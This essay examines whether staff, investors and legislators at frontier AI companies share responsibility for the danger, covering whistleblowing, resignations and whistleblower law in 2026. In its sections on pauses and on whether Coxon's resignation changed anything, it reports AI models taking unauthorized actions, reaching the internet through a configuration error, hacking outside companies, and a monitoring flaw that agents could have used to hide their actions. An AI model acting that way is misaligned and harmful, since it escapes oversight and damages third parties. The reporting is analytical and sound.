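Safety research often makes a product better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give answers they prefer. Researchers regard this as an alignment technique, but it also turned language models into chatbots that people wanted to use. 80,000 Hours accepts that the technique arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that much alignment research still reduces the danger on balance.

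Some critics think technical safety research at these companies does more harm than good. They argue that the companies favour research that helps train the next model and neglect the harder problem of controlling systems much more intelligent than people. Even a test for dangerous abilities can give engineers a score to improve. On this view, Piet's research mostly helps the company continue, or gives it an excuse to.

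Whether the critics are right depends on how much the research reduces the risk for each month it brings superintelligence forward. In the earlier example, ten more years of research reduced the chance of extinction from 20 to 10 percent, or about one percentage point a year. Suppose Piet's team lowers the risk by half a point, but its work makes the models so popular that new investment brings superintelligence forward by three months. Losing those three months of research adds a quarter of a point, so the team still lowers the risk overall. If its work brings superintelligence forward by more than six months, the team raises the risk overall.

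Nobody knows either number for a real team. A delay might also be worth less than the example assumes. 80,000 Hours warns that computing power could keep growing during the delay and make later progress more abrupt. Still, Piet can find out who uses his results. If his company's product teams adopt them within weeks and no other safety researchers ever do, the critics' description probably fits him.

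Another objection is that safety staff make a company look trustworthy. A graduate may take a job like Nora's partly because Piet's team reassures her, and a legislator like Walter may decide for the same reason that the company doesn't need regulating. Carlsmith tries to prevent this by saying publicly how far he endorses Anthropic and where he disagrees with it. Few employees have enough readers for that to work. Piet could at least refuse to appear in recruitment material and, if applicants ask, tell them what he thinks the danger is.

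Staying may also change Piet's mind for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", pay so high that people don't leave when they think they should, and advises staff to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. An employee who owns shares could therefore lose money from pauses that he may have joined the company to encourage.

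Carlsmith tries to live so that he could afford to leave or to have his shares lose value. He won't promise that his views will never move towards his colleagues', because they might have good arguments. That is reasonable, but it is hard for an employee to tell whether he was persuaded by a good argument or by hearing the same opinion every day. It helps that Carlsmith published his views before he joined, so other people can see what has changed. Piet could do the same with less effort by writing down his estimate of the danger, with his reasons, and giving it to a friend outside the industry.

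The company can also change what Piet does. According to 80,000 Hours, companies have encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles. Staff can also move the other way. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and similar projects, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others. Nora might become a safety researcher without changing employers. Her managers could move her back once the next training run begins, so neither she nor Piet can rely on a job title to decide whether the work is acceptable.

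### The doctor who treats torture victims

Lepora and Millum (2011), in *The Tortured Patient*, defend people who become complicit for the sake of a victim. Suppose guards have beaten a prisoner so badly that he may die without expert care, and they will torture him again if he recovers. A doctor who treats him does what the torturers want, but if she refuses, she abandons her patient. Lepora and Millum argue that she should ask the prisoner whether he wants treatment. If he does, she may be right to give it, even though this makes her complicit in the torture.

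Her reasons matter. Another doctor might give the same treatment because the torturers pay him. The difference between them would show if the prisoner and the torturers wanted different things, because the first doctor would follow the prisoner's wishes and the second would follow the torturers'. Lepora and Millum think the first doctor is only slightly complicit, because she helps the torturers without sharing their aims.

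Henry Shue doubts that the argument works for torture, since torturers may destroy a victim's ability to decide anything. Lepora and Goodin reply in *On complicity and compromise* that turning the victim away for that reason would leave him with no help. Turning him away might even further the torture, if the torturers were trying to make him feel like a helpless child.

A doctor who accepts complicity takes on several duties:

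- She must act only for the reasons that justify her involvement. Profit and promotion are not among them, although a credible threat to her life might excuse her.
- She must give the torturers as little help as she can. If they want a medical certificate, she should mention the heart condition that could kill the prisoner but leave out his fears, which they could exploit.
- She should secretly collect evidence of the torture and give it to investigators as soon as possible.
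- She must accept moderate risks to herself.

Piet's excuse is weaker than the doctor's in some respects. She can ask her patient whether he wants her help on these terms, but Piet can't ask 8 billion people. Her patient also needs treatment today, and Lepora and Millum argue that she shouldn't neglect him for the sake of speculative political benefits from refusing. The good Piet does is speculative too, so he can't dismiss the benefits of refusing so quickly. On the other hand, his managers presumably want the model to be safe, whereas the torturers want their prisoner alive so they can hurt him.

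If Piet stays, he has similar duties. He should choose research because it reduces the danger, and report a finding even if it would delay a release. He should turn down work that mainly makes the model more pleasant to use, and press the company to share safety methods that its rivals could adopt. Like the doctor, he should keep a dated record of what he warned about and what his managers did.

Secretly copying company documents would raise legal problems, so Piet needs someone he can properly give his evidence to. Lepora and Millum suggest an international "ethical ombudsman" to whom doctors could report in confidence. According to Mathur, Amodei wants the law to put independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access much like an employee's. These evaluators could serve the same purpose if staff could speak to them without a manager present.

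### Whether insiders have changed decisions

All this assumes that Piet can reduce the danger. The doctor can see whether her patient lives, but an alignment researcher may work for years without knowing whether he has changed anything.

The strongest evidence from 2026 concerns OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the model's rollout in September over safety concerns raised by its researchers. Giving up a product launch was a real sacrifice for the company. We still need to know whether its leaders had intended to release the model anyway, and whether the researchers persuaded them or merely passed on test results that no company could have ignored.

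Several other pauses followed incidents. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). An incident like that gives any company a reason to stop, even one that usually ignores its safety staff, but somebody then had to find and repair the faults. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed flaws they found.

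People outside the company found faults too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety. The reviewers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though they hadn't verified this. Someone with Piet's skills might therefore be able to do much of the same good without joining an AI company, as long as the companies give outside reviewers access.

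On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until January, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

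One would expect this if safety staff had influence, but there are other explanations. Part of the purpose was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Shareholders also want the weights protected from theft, because they are the company's most valuable property. Public pressure may have helped too. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk after Jacob Coxon resigned in September. The announcement also came 11 days after Anthropic's stock-market debut, by which time the company had raised $81 billion and could more easily afford to wait.

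There is also evidence that companies overrule or neglect their safety staff. OpenAI publicly promised 20 percent of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling systems more intelligent than people. According to 80,000 Hours, the team reportedly never got it, several senior safety staff left in spring 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. A new recruit like Piet would probably have less influence than those researchers, who had a public promise of support.

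Insiders can also win a safety commitment and later lose it. In 2023 Anthropic wrote a responsible scaling policy, which tied the safeguards it must have to the dangerous abilities of its models. 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies the following year, which would be a large achievement for the people behind it. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It isn't clear whether safety staff opposed the change, and some may have supported it.

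That same month, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned. He didn't give a specific reason, but he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

Staff can change a company's decision when enough of them act together, but they won't necessarily use that influence to make the company more cautious. In late 2023 OpenAI's board, which was supposed to supervise the chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed him for allegedly being dishonest. Employees opposed the board and threatened to leave, and Altman returned.

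### What would show that influence is real

The best evidence that safety staff influence a company's decisions would be a dated record showing that the company planned to do something profitable, its safety staff objected, and its leaders changed the plan before any incident or public outcry. One such case would prove that influence is possible. To show that it is common, the company would have to publish the objections it rejected as well as those it accepted.

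It would also have to report what the company would have had to give up to accept each objection. Suppose safety staff object ten times in a year. The company accepts nine objections, each of which delays a release by a day, and rejects the tenth, which would have delayed one by 90 days. The company can truthfully say it accepts 90 percent of its safety team's advice, although it accepted only 9 of the 99 days of delay the team asked for.

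Comparing companies would also help. If two companies got similarly alarming test results, and the one whose safety staff could block a release waited while the other went ahead, this would suggest that the staff influenced the decision. Independent evaluators could collect this evidence without publishing trade secrets. They could also privately ask safety staff which decisions they thought they had changed, then check with the executives who made those decisions.

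Even then, Piet would know only that safety staff have influence as a group. His own contribution depends on how replaceable he is. 80,000 Hours says that safety jobs can be very hard to fill, while others report that far more people want them than the companies can hire. Both may be true if most applicants lack the necessary experience. Piet's contribution would then be small unless he is an unusually good researcher.

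### Deciding in advance when to leave

Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. A promise like that is much more useful if the company states beforehand what evidence would convince it.

The same applies to Piet. Carlsmith says he would have a strong reason to leave if working at Anthropic prevented him from writing publicly as he intends to. He has agreed that the company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but that he can otherwise write freely if he makes it clear that he speaks only for himself. This is a good start because he can notice when the condition fails. Piet could draw up a fuller list before he joins, such as this one:

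| Piet leaves if | How he would know |
|---|---|
| For six months, most of his time goes to making models more capable or easier to sell | He keeps a weekly log of his work |
| For six months, his team gets less than 75 percent of the computing power that the company promised it | He compares the promise with the team's usage records |
| The company trains or releases a model without a safeguard that it had called necessary | He compares the decision with the written policy |
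| His managers forbid him to tell regulators or independent evaluators how dangerous he thinks the work is | He asks for permission in writing |
| Two friends with no money in AI review his reasons each year, and both think he should go | They write down their verdicts |

Choosing the figures early matters more than their exact values, because a company rarely asks a safety researcher to give up his principles all at once. It may ask him to help with a launch for two weeks, and then with another, and each request will seem too small to resign over. He also needs savings so that he can afford to act on the list, and he would be wise to sell his shares when the company allows it.

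Leaving too readily also has a downside. A researcher who resigned in February when Anthropic dropped its pledge would not have been there in November, when the company delayed its next model and moved more people to safety work. This is why the third condition depends on what the company does, not on whether it rewrites its policy. But a company could avoid triggering the condition by deleting a safeguard from the policy before training the model. Piet should therefore keep a copy of the policy in force when he joined and judge the company by that version.

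## When complicity requires quitting or speaking out, and what doing so has achieved

Piet's list covers when to leave, but not whether to speak out as he goes. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it "voice". A manager has more reason to listen to a complaint from someone who might leave, so the possibility of exit can strengthen voice. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about a problem go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained loudest sent their goods by road instead, so managers heard less from them.

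AI companies could lose their critics in the same way, because a worried engineer can usually find another well-paid job. Hirschman thought loyalty helped, since loyal people try speaking up before they leave. But an employee who is too loyal to ever leave can't credibly threaten to quit.

Suppose some employees ask for a change that would cost their company *C*, and the company would lose *L* if they left. If it cares only about money and thinks they will leave with probability *q* unless it agrees, it gives way when

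*q* × *L* > *C*

Nora's departure might cost $2 million in delays. To get a $1 million safety test by threatening to quit, she has to convince her managers that she is more than 50 percent likely to leave. Her threat alone would not get them to cancel a training run worth $1 billion, but a threat by 800 people like her would, if the managers thought it more than 62.5 percent likely that all of them would leave.

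Hirschman also saw that leaving an organization doesn't always free people from its effects. Parents who take their child out of a bad state school still live among the people it educates. Nora can't escape the danger by resigning either, so she has reason to keep objecting after she leaves.

### Two accounts of the duty to speak

In 1981 the philosopher Richard De George asked whether Ford's engineers should have gone public about the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He gave five conditions for blowing the whistle:

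- The company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
- The employee has told her immediate superior about the danger.
- If that achieved nothing, she has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board.
- She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
- She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

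Employees may go public if they meet the first three conditions, and they have a duty to if they meet all five. Nora might meet the first three, at least if a serious risk of harm is enough. But impartial experts disagree about the danger, so she would struggle to find documents that convince them, and she can hardly expect one engineer's warning to stop a race. Under De George's conditions, then, almost no one at an AI company has a duty to speak out. The conditions also have the odd result that the less a company listens to criticism, the weaker its employees' duty to expose it.

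Michael Davis objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that real whistleblowers seldom prevent any harm. His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather in 1986. After the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven, Boisjoly told a presidential commission what his company had known. Davis argues that Boisjoly had a duty to testify even though it was too late to save the crew, because otherwise he would have been helping the company hide its part in the disaster.

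Davis calls this the complicity theory. Under it, someone must reveal what she has learned through her work if she belongs voluntarily to a legitimate organisation, believes that it is doing something seriously wrong, and believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she stays silent. Both beliefs must be justified and true. The duty doesn't depend on her chance of success, so Nora can't escape it by saying that nobody will listen.

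But Davis's theory leaves out people who contribute nothing to the wrong. Suppose a cleaner finds a memo about a danger that the company has hidden. She should surely tell someone, and De George can explain why, since she may be able to prevent the harm. It seems best to accept both reasons. Anyone who can prevent a serious harm without sacrificing too much has a reason to speak, and those who helped create the danger have a further reason that remains even when they are unlikely to prevent the harm.

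Both theories assume that the employee knows something the public doesn't. Nora would reveal nothing by announcing that AI might kill everyone, since the heads of the leading companies have already said so. She could reveal details, such as what a safety test found or what her managers say in private. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon made a claim of this kind in his posts, saying that many executives and senior researchers express fear privately but soften their language for the press.

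### What quitting leaves undone

If building the next model is wrong and nothing outweighs the wrong of Nora's taking part, she has to stop doing that work. She could resign, refuse the task or move to another team. She needs to leave the company only if it won't give her acceptable work, or if staying would itself do harm, for instance by reassuring recruits.

Resigning doesn't cancel Nora's responsibility for what she has already done. On Kutz's view, a crewman who asked for a transfer the day after the Dresden raid would still be one of the people who burned the city. On a causal view, Nora may go on contributing after she leaves, because her former colleagues can train new models with her code. She would then still have the duty to speak that Davis describes, since her past work would still contribute to the wrong if she said nothing.

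Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, an accomplice who has helped to prepare a crime can escape liability if she ends her involvement before it happens. She must also make her earlier help wholly ineffective, warn the police in time, or make some other proper effort to prevent the crime. Nora can't take her code back or erase what she taught her colleagues, so a warning is probably the best she can do.

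If Nora leaves silently, regulators don't learn what she knows and colleagues who trusted her judgement don't learn that she has changed her mind. She may also keep shares that rise in value if the company wins the race. Coxon has dealt with that problem by pledging to donate his equity, as Zvi noted in *AI #195* in November.

How much risk an employee must take depends partly on how well she could withstand the consequences. An engineer with several million dollars in savings can support herself through a long dispute with her former employer. A junior colleague on a work visa may have 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor or leave the country. It would be unreasonable to expect the same of both, though the junior colleague could still give evidence to a regulator in confidence.

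### What the law protects

American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. Most whistleblower laws protect only those who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI staff is legal. For example, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body.

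The three most relevant measures compare as follows in late 2026:

| | Status | Who it covers | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |
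| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | Security flaws, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department or a superior, among others |
| EU whistleblower directive | Has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, former workers and contractors, among others | Breaches of EU law | The company, regulators and, in some cases, the public |

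California law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill because it has no such threshold. Extinction would meet the threshold, so if that is what Nora fears, her bigger problem is the rule about which employees are protected. Piet probably qualifies because his job is to deal with risk, but Nora may not, since she makes the models more capable.

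If Nora's managers tell the public that a model is safe when they have test results that show otherwise, she can also report the false statement to the government. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an older California law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the government. But she can't rely on SB 53 to protect her if she goes to a newspaper or posts on social media, as Coxon did.

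The main federal proposal, the U.S. Congress's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), went to a Senate committee in May 2025. It would let a worker who suffered retaliation get her job back and receive twice her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that 22 groups have endorsed it. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that the bill was still pending in November.

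Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the Senate failed to bring that bill to the floor in a 50 to 46 vote. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, says the Senate may negotiate with the House using only the Senate committee's version. An amendment meant for the Senate floor would then have to be added to the bill some other way.

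When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, its staff gained protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. An employee could use it if she thought the company had lied to investors about safety, but not if the company had honestly disclosed a dangerous plan to them.

EU law gives the most protection to people who go public. It can protect someone who speaks to the press if the company and the regulators have failed to act in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent. It also requires the employer to prove that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report, as California law does once the employee has shown that her report contributed to it. This matters because companies rarely say they are punishing a critic. In January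 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. EU law would help an engineer in San Francisco much less, however, because European courts can't easily make an American company reinstate her.

### Rotblat leaves quietly

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared that Hitler would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned the attempt, and he asked to leave. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalls that security officers had a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that the evidence was false and they let him leave, but he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reasons. The official story was that he was worried about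 his wife in Poland.

Rotblat quit work on the bomb without making a demand or telling his colleagues why, and they tested one seven months later. Some of them might have shared his doubts, but we can't know how many would have followed him if he had told them. Many physicists had strong reasons to stay, since the war with Japan was still going on.

Rotblat's influence came later. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and in 1995 he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Supporters credit Pugwash with helping to make possible the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But governments had other motives for signing, including public alarm about fallout and the scare of the Cuban missile crisis. His career at least shows that someone who leaves silently can still speak out for decades afterwards.

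### Google staff and the Pentagon

In spring 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them eventually signed a letter asking the company to cancel its contract and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired the following year, and then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

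This is one of the clearest successes technology workers have had, but granting their request cost Google little money. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, although some executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Nearly 5 percent of the staff had signed, and Google was competing hard for AI researchers. Bad publicity may have mattered as much as the risk of losing staff. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

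A similar letter failed in 2026. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Google instead became one of eight companies to let the Pentagon use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Only about a third of 1 percent of the staff had signed. Google also stood to lose more by refusing than in 2018, because the government had become a larger customer for AI, and rivals such as OpenAI were ready to take the work.

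Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after the company signed a deal that, according to NDTV, permitted "killer drones". By then, the only decision his departure could influence was whether his managers would get out of the deal. If he wanted to stop it, a threat to resign would have been more useful while they were still negotiating.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Within three days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman a job, and the employees wrote that it would hire them too. By the night of 21 November, Altman had agreed to return, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept his seat.

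The threat to leave was unusually credible because the staff could move together to a company that wanted them, and OpenAI would hardly have existed without them. In the inequality, *q* was high and *L* was almost the whole value of the company. The board was also weak, since one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman signed the letter.

But Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, and they might have succeeded without the staff. The employees had money at stake too, because his dismissal put in doubt a planned deal that would have let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. We therefore can't assume that 700 people would make the same threat to stop a dangerous training run, when doing so might cost them money.

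### The price of criticising OpenAI

Several people left OpenAI over safety in spring 2024, including Daniel Kokotajlo in April. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, OpenAI wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing. Other departing staff had faced similar terms. About a week after journalists reported this in May, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's vested shares and released former employees from such agreements.

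The press coverage was surely decisive, but there would have been no story if Kokotajlo and others had not been willing to risk their money. OpenAI also lost very little by giving way, and the terms were hard to defend in public.

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. He wanted the company to put far more of its effort into preparing for powerful AI. This would have cost much more than changing a severance agreement, and he achieved much less. OpenAI set up a safety committee on its board later that month, but announced at the same time that it had begun training its next major model.

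In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't protect warnings about activity that was risky but legal. They asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. California's SB 53 now protects some of these warnings, but not when employees make them to the public.

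### The letter and resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. He was one of several safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who left publicly within about a week (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). He made no specific demand and planned to devote himself to poetry. Anthropic weakened its safety policy that month.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, about 100 times as many people as signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024. Nolan says they asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. But a company can agree with the letter and carry on as before, because building such tools doesn't commit anyone to use them, and asking for them is not a threat to stop work.

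Coxon's resignation in September attracted more attention than any of the others. The identification number of his first post encodes the time, which was 00:04 UTC on 9 September, or 5:04 p.m. on Tuesday 8 September in San Francisco. Most other reports give one of these two dates, but Nolan mistakenly dates the resignation to Monday.

He had worked at OpenAI since July 2023 and moved to Anthropic only in July 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Anthropic presumably lost little when he left, since he had been there for about two months. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he accepted that his departure alone wouldn't slow the race. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" and suggested agreements between companies on their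 pace or a temporary ban on some advances, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

Coxon's case differed from others because Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks supported him while staying at Anthropic. Companies can dismiss someone who leaves as disgruntled and someone who stays as unwilling to act on his beliefs, but it is much harder to dismiss both at once.

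Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace frontier development, and Altman and Elon Musk backed parts of it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed to "the right path forward". On 14 September Bilal Chughtai announced that he had left DeepMind, where he had worked on safety. According to Asianet Newsable, he said AI could kill everyone and asked the companies to coordinate to end their "manic race". His announcement came too late to have caused any of these endorsements.

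### Dismissals and new demands

People have continued to leave. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, October 2026).

That autumn OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, is the fullest account. The three had argued for more cooperation with outside experts and warned colleagues about new designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow. While investigating a leak about the design of its models, OpenAI found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside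 safety researcher.

OpenAI says it fired the three employees for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and that nobody explained in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the press. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the company's reasons were probably a pretext. He points out in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the reasons were weak and differed from person to person, although the company fired all three at the same hour.

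That is suspicious, but OpenAI may have had evidence it didn't want to publish. It could show that evidence to an independent reviewer without revealing its designs to the public. SB 53 might not help the three even if their account is correct, because it doesn't protect disclosures to outside researchers.

Whoever is right, the dismissals have made speaking out more dangerous. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If so, OpenAI will hear fewer objections from its staff, and those who can't accept the risk will have to leave.

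The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's board in October asking it to work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI has since disclosed a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, but METR said OpenAI had removed some findings from what METR could share. Anthropic went further by agreeing to give METR staff access much like an employee's, though it told its own employees not to discuss its models' designs with them.

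Protest has also had a limited effect on Anthropic's lobbying. Wiblin reports that the company privately circulated a draft federal law that would have made it very hard for the government to stop a dangerous training run. After heavy criticism online, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws. By Wiblin's account, the critics did not win the concession he thinks matters most, because states would still be unable to halt training themselves.

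### Did Coxon change anything?

It is tempting to conclude that Coxon's resignation led Amodei to call for a slower pace. The order of events over the whole summer, including the security incidents listed in Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, makes this much less certain:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that someone has broken into its systems |
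| 21 July | OpenAI says that its agent was responsible |
| By 29 July | More than 1,300 employees call for ways to slow AI development |
| 30 July | Anthropic says that its models hacked three companies during tests |
| 26 August | METR publishes its report on the Hugging Face attack |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for the industry to pace development |

The incidents could have caused both the resignation and the essay. Coxon told the *Journal* that METR's report shocked him. Amodei had at least as much reason to be alarmed, since his own company's models had broken into other companies. If the same events persuaded both men, the essay might have appeared that month even without Coxon's resignation.

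Executives had also been moving in this direction for some time. Hassabis had proposed an industry standards body. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the *Journal*'s first report of the resignation, says Amodei and his colleagues had by then called on the industry to slow down. The phrase "pace the frontier" in the title of Amodei's essay echoes the July letter, so the 1,300 people who signed it may deserve some of the credit Coxon has received.

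In August, OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, before Coxon had said anything. When Sharma resigned in February, there had been no comparable incident, and his company made no visible concession. These episodes suggest that incidents influence companies more than resignations do. But two cases are too few to be sure, and a resignation may have the most effect just after an incident, when people are ready to believe the person resigning.

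There is better evidence that Coxon affected the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a surge of attention, although the executives' own statements soon added to it. An executive who already wanted to speak might have found it easier to do so once the subject was in the news.

Suppose there was already an 80 percent chance after the summer's incidents that Amodei would make his call by the end of September, and Coxon raised it to 90 percent. Given that Amodei made the call, the chance that he did so because of Coxon is only 1 in 9. Those ten percentage points might still be well worth one person's job. To improve these guesses, we would need to know when Amodei began drafting the essay and what he changed after 8 September.

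### The protests nobody hears about

Wiblin calls the record of people who hold AI companies to account "pretty remarkable" for the effort that has gone into it. He may be right, but the famous cases make protest look more effective than it is. Suppose that staff protest 100 times and succeed 10 times. If the press reports nine of the 10 successes but only nine of the 90 failures, protest will seem to the public to work half the time rather than one time in ten.

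The same bias affects resignations. Nobody counts the engineers who left for a university or a start-up because they were uneasy and didn't want a fight. We remember Rotblat partly because he later won a Nobel Prize. If another physicist left the Manhattan Project for the same reasons and never spoke of it, we wouldn't know.

The public record probably exaggerates the success of open protest and omits much of what people achieve by objecting in private. An engineer who persuades her manager to delay a release by a month has achieved something, but neither of them is likely to tell a journalist. A company may also drop a bad idea because it expects its staff to object, which leaves no protest to record.

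The known cases still have a pattern that isn't just a result of which ones became famous. Staff have won when they asked for a small concession, as with the non-disparagement terms, or when they could leave together, as at OpenAI in 2023. No company has yet agreed to stop building more powerful models because its employees asked it to. Amodei's delay of one model until January comes closest, but his staff may have had little to do with that.

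Nora might therefore do more by organising a refusal than by resigning alone. Employees could sign a confidential pledge to stop work on a training run if 200 of them sign. A lawyer could count the signatures and reveal them only once there are enough. Nobody would have to refuse alone, and the company would have to take the threat seriously as soon as it learned of it. The signatories would still be taking a risk, because federal labour law protects employees who act together over their own pay and conditions, but it is much less clear that it protects people who refuse to work because of a danger to everyone else.

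## Investors and policymakers as contributors

Gwen, the small shareholder, and Walter, the legislator who voted against the safety bill, could not sign such a pledge because neither works on a training run. But a frontier AI company needs money and legal permission as much as it needs engineers.

### Where an investor's money goes

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls it the largest initial public offering in history. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic issued about 956 million of these shares and existing holders sold the rest, so more than 97% of what investors paid went to Anthropic, before fees.

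Trading then opened at $111.50. Someone who bought a share at that price paid another investor, not Anthropic. Gwen is in the same position, but people who bought in the offering funded the company as directly as a venture capitalist does. Many of those buyers may have been ordinary savers, since *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20 percent of the shares for ordinary savers.

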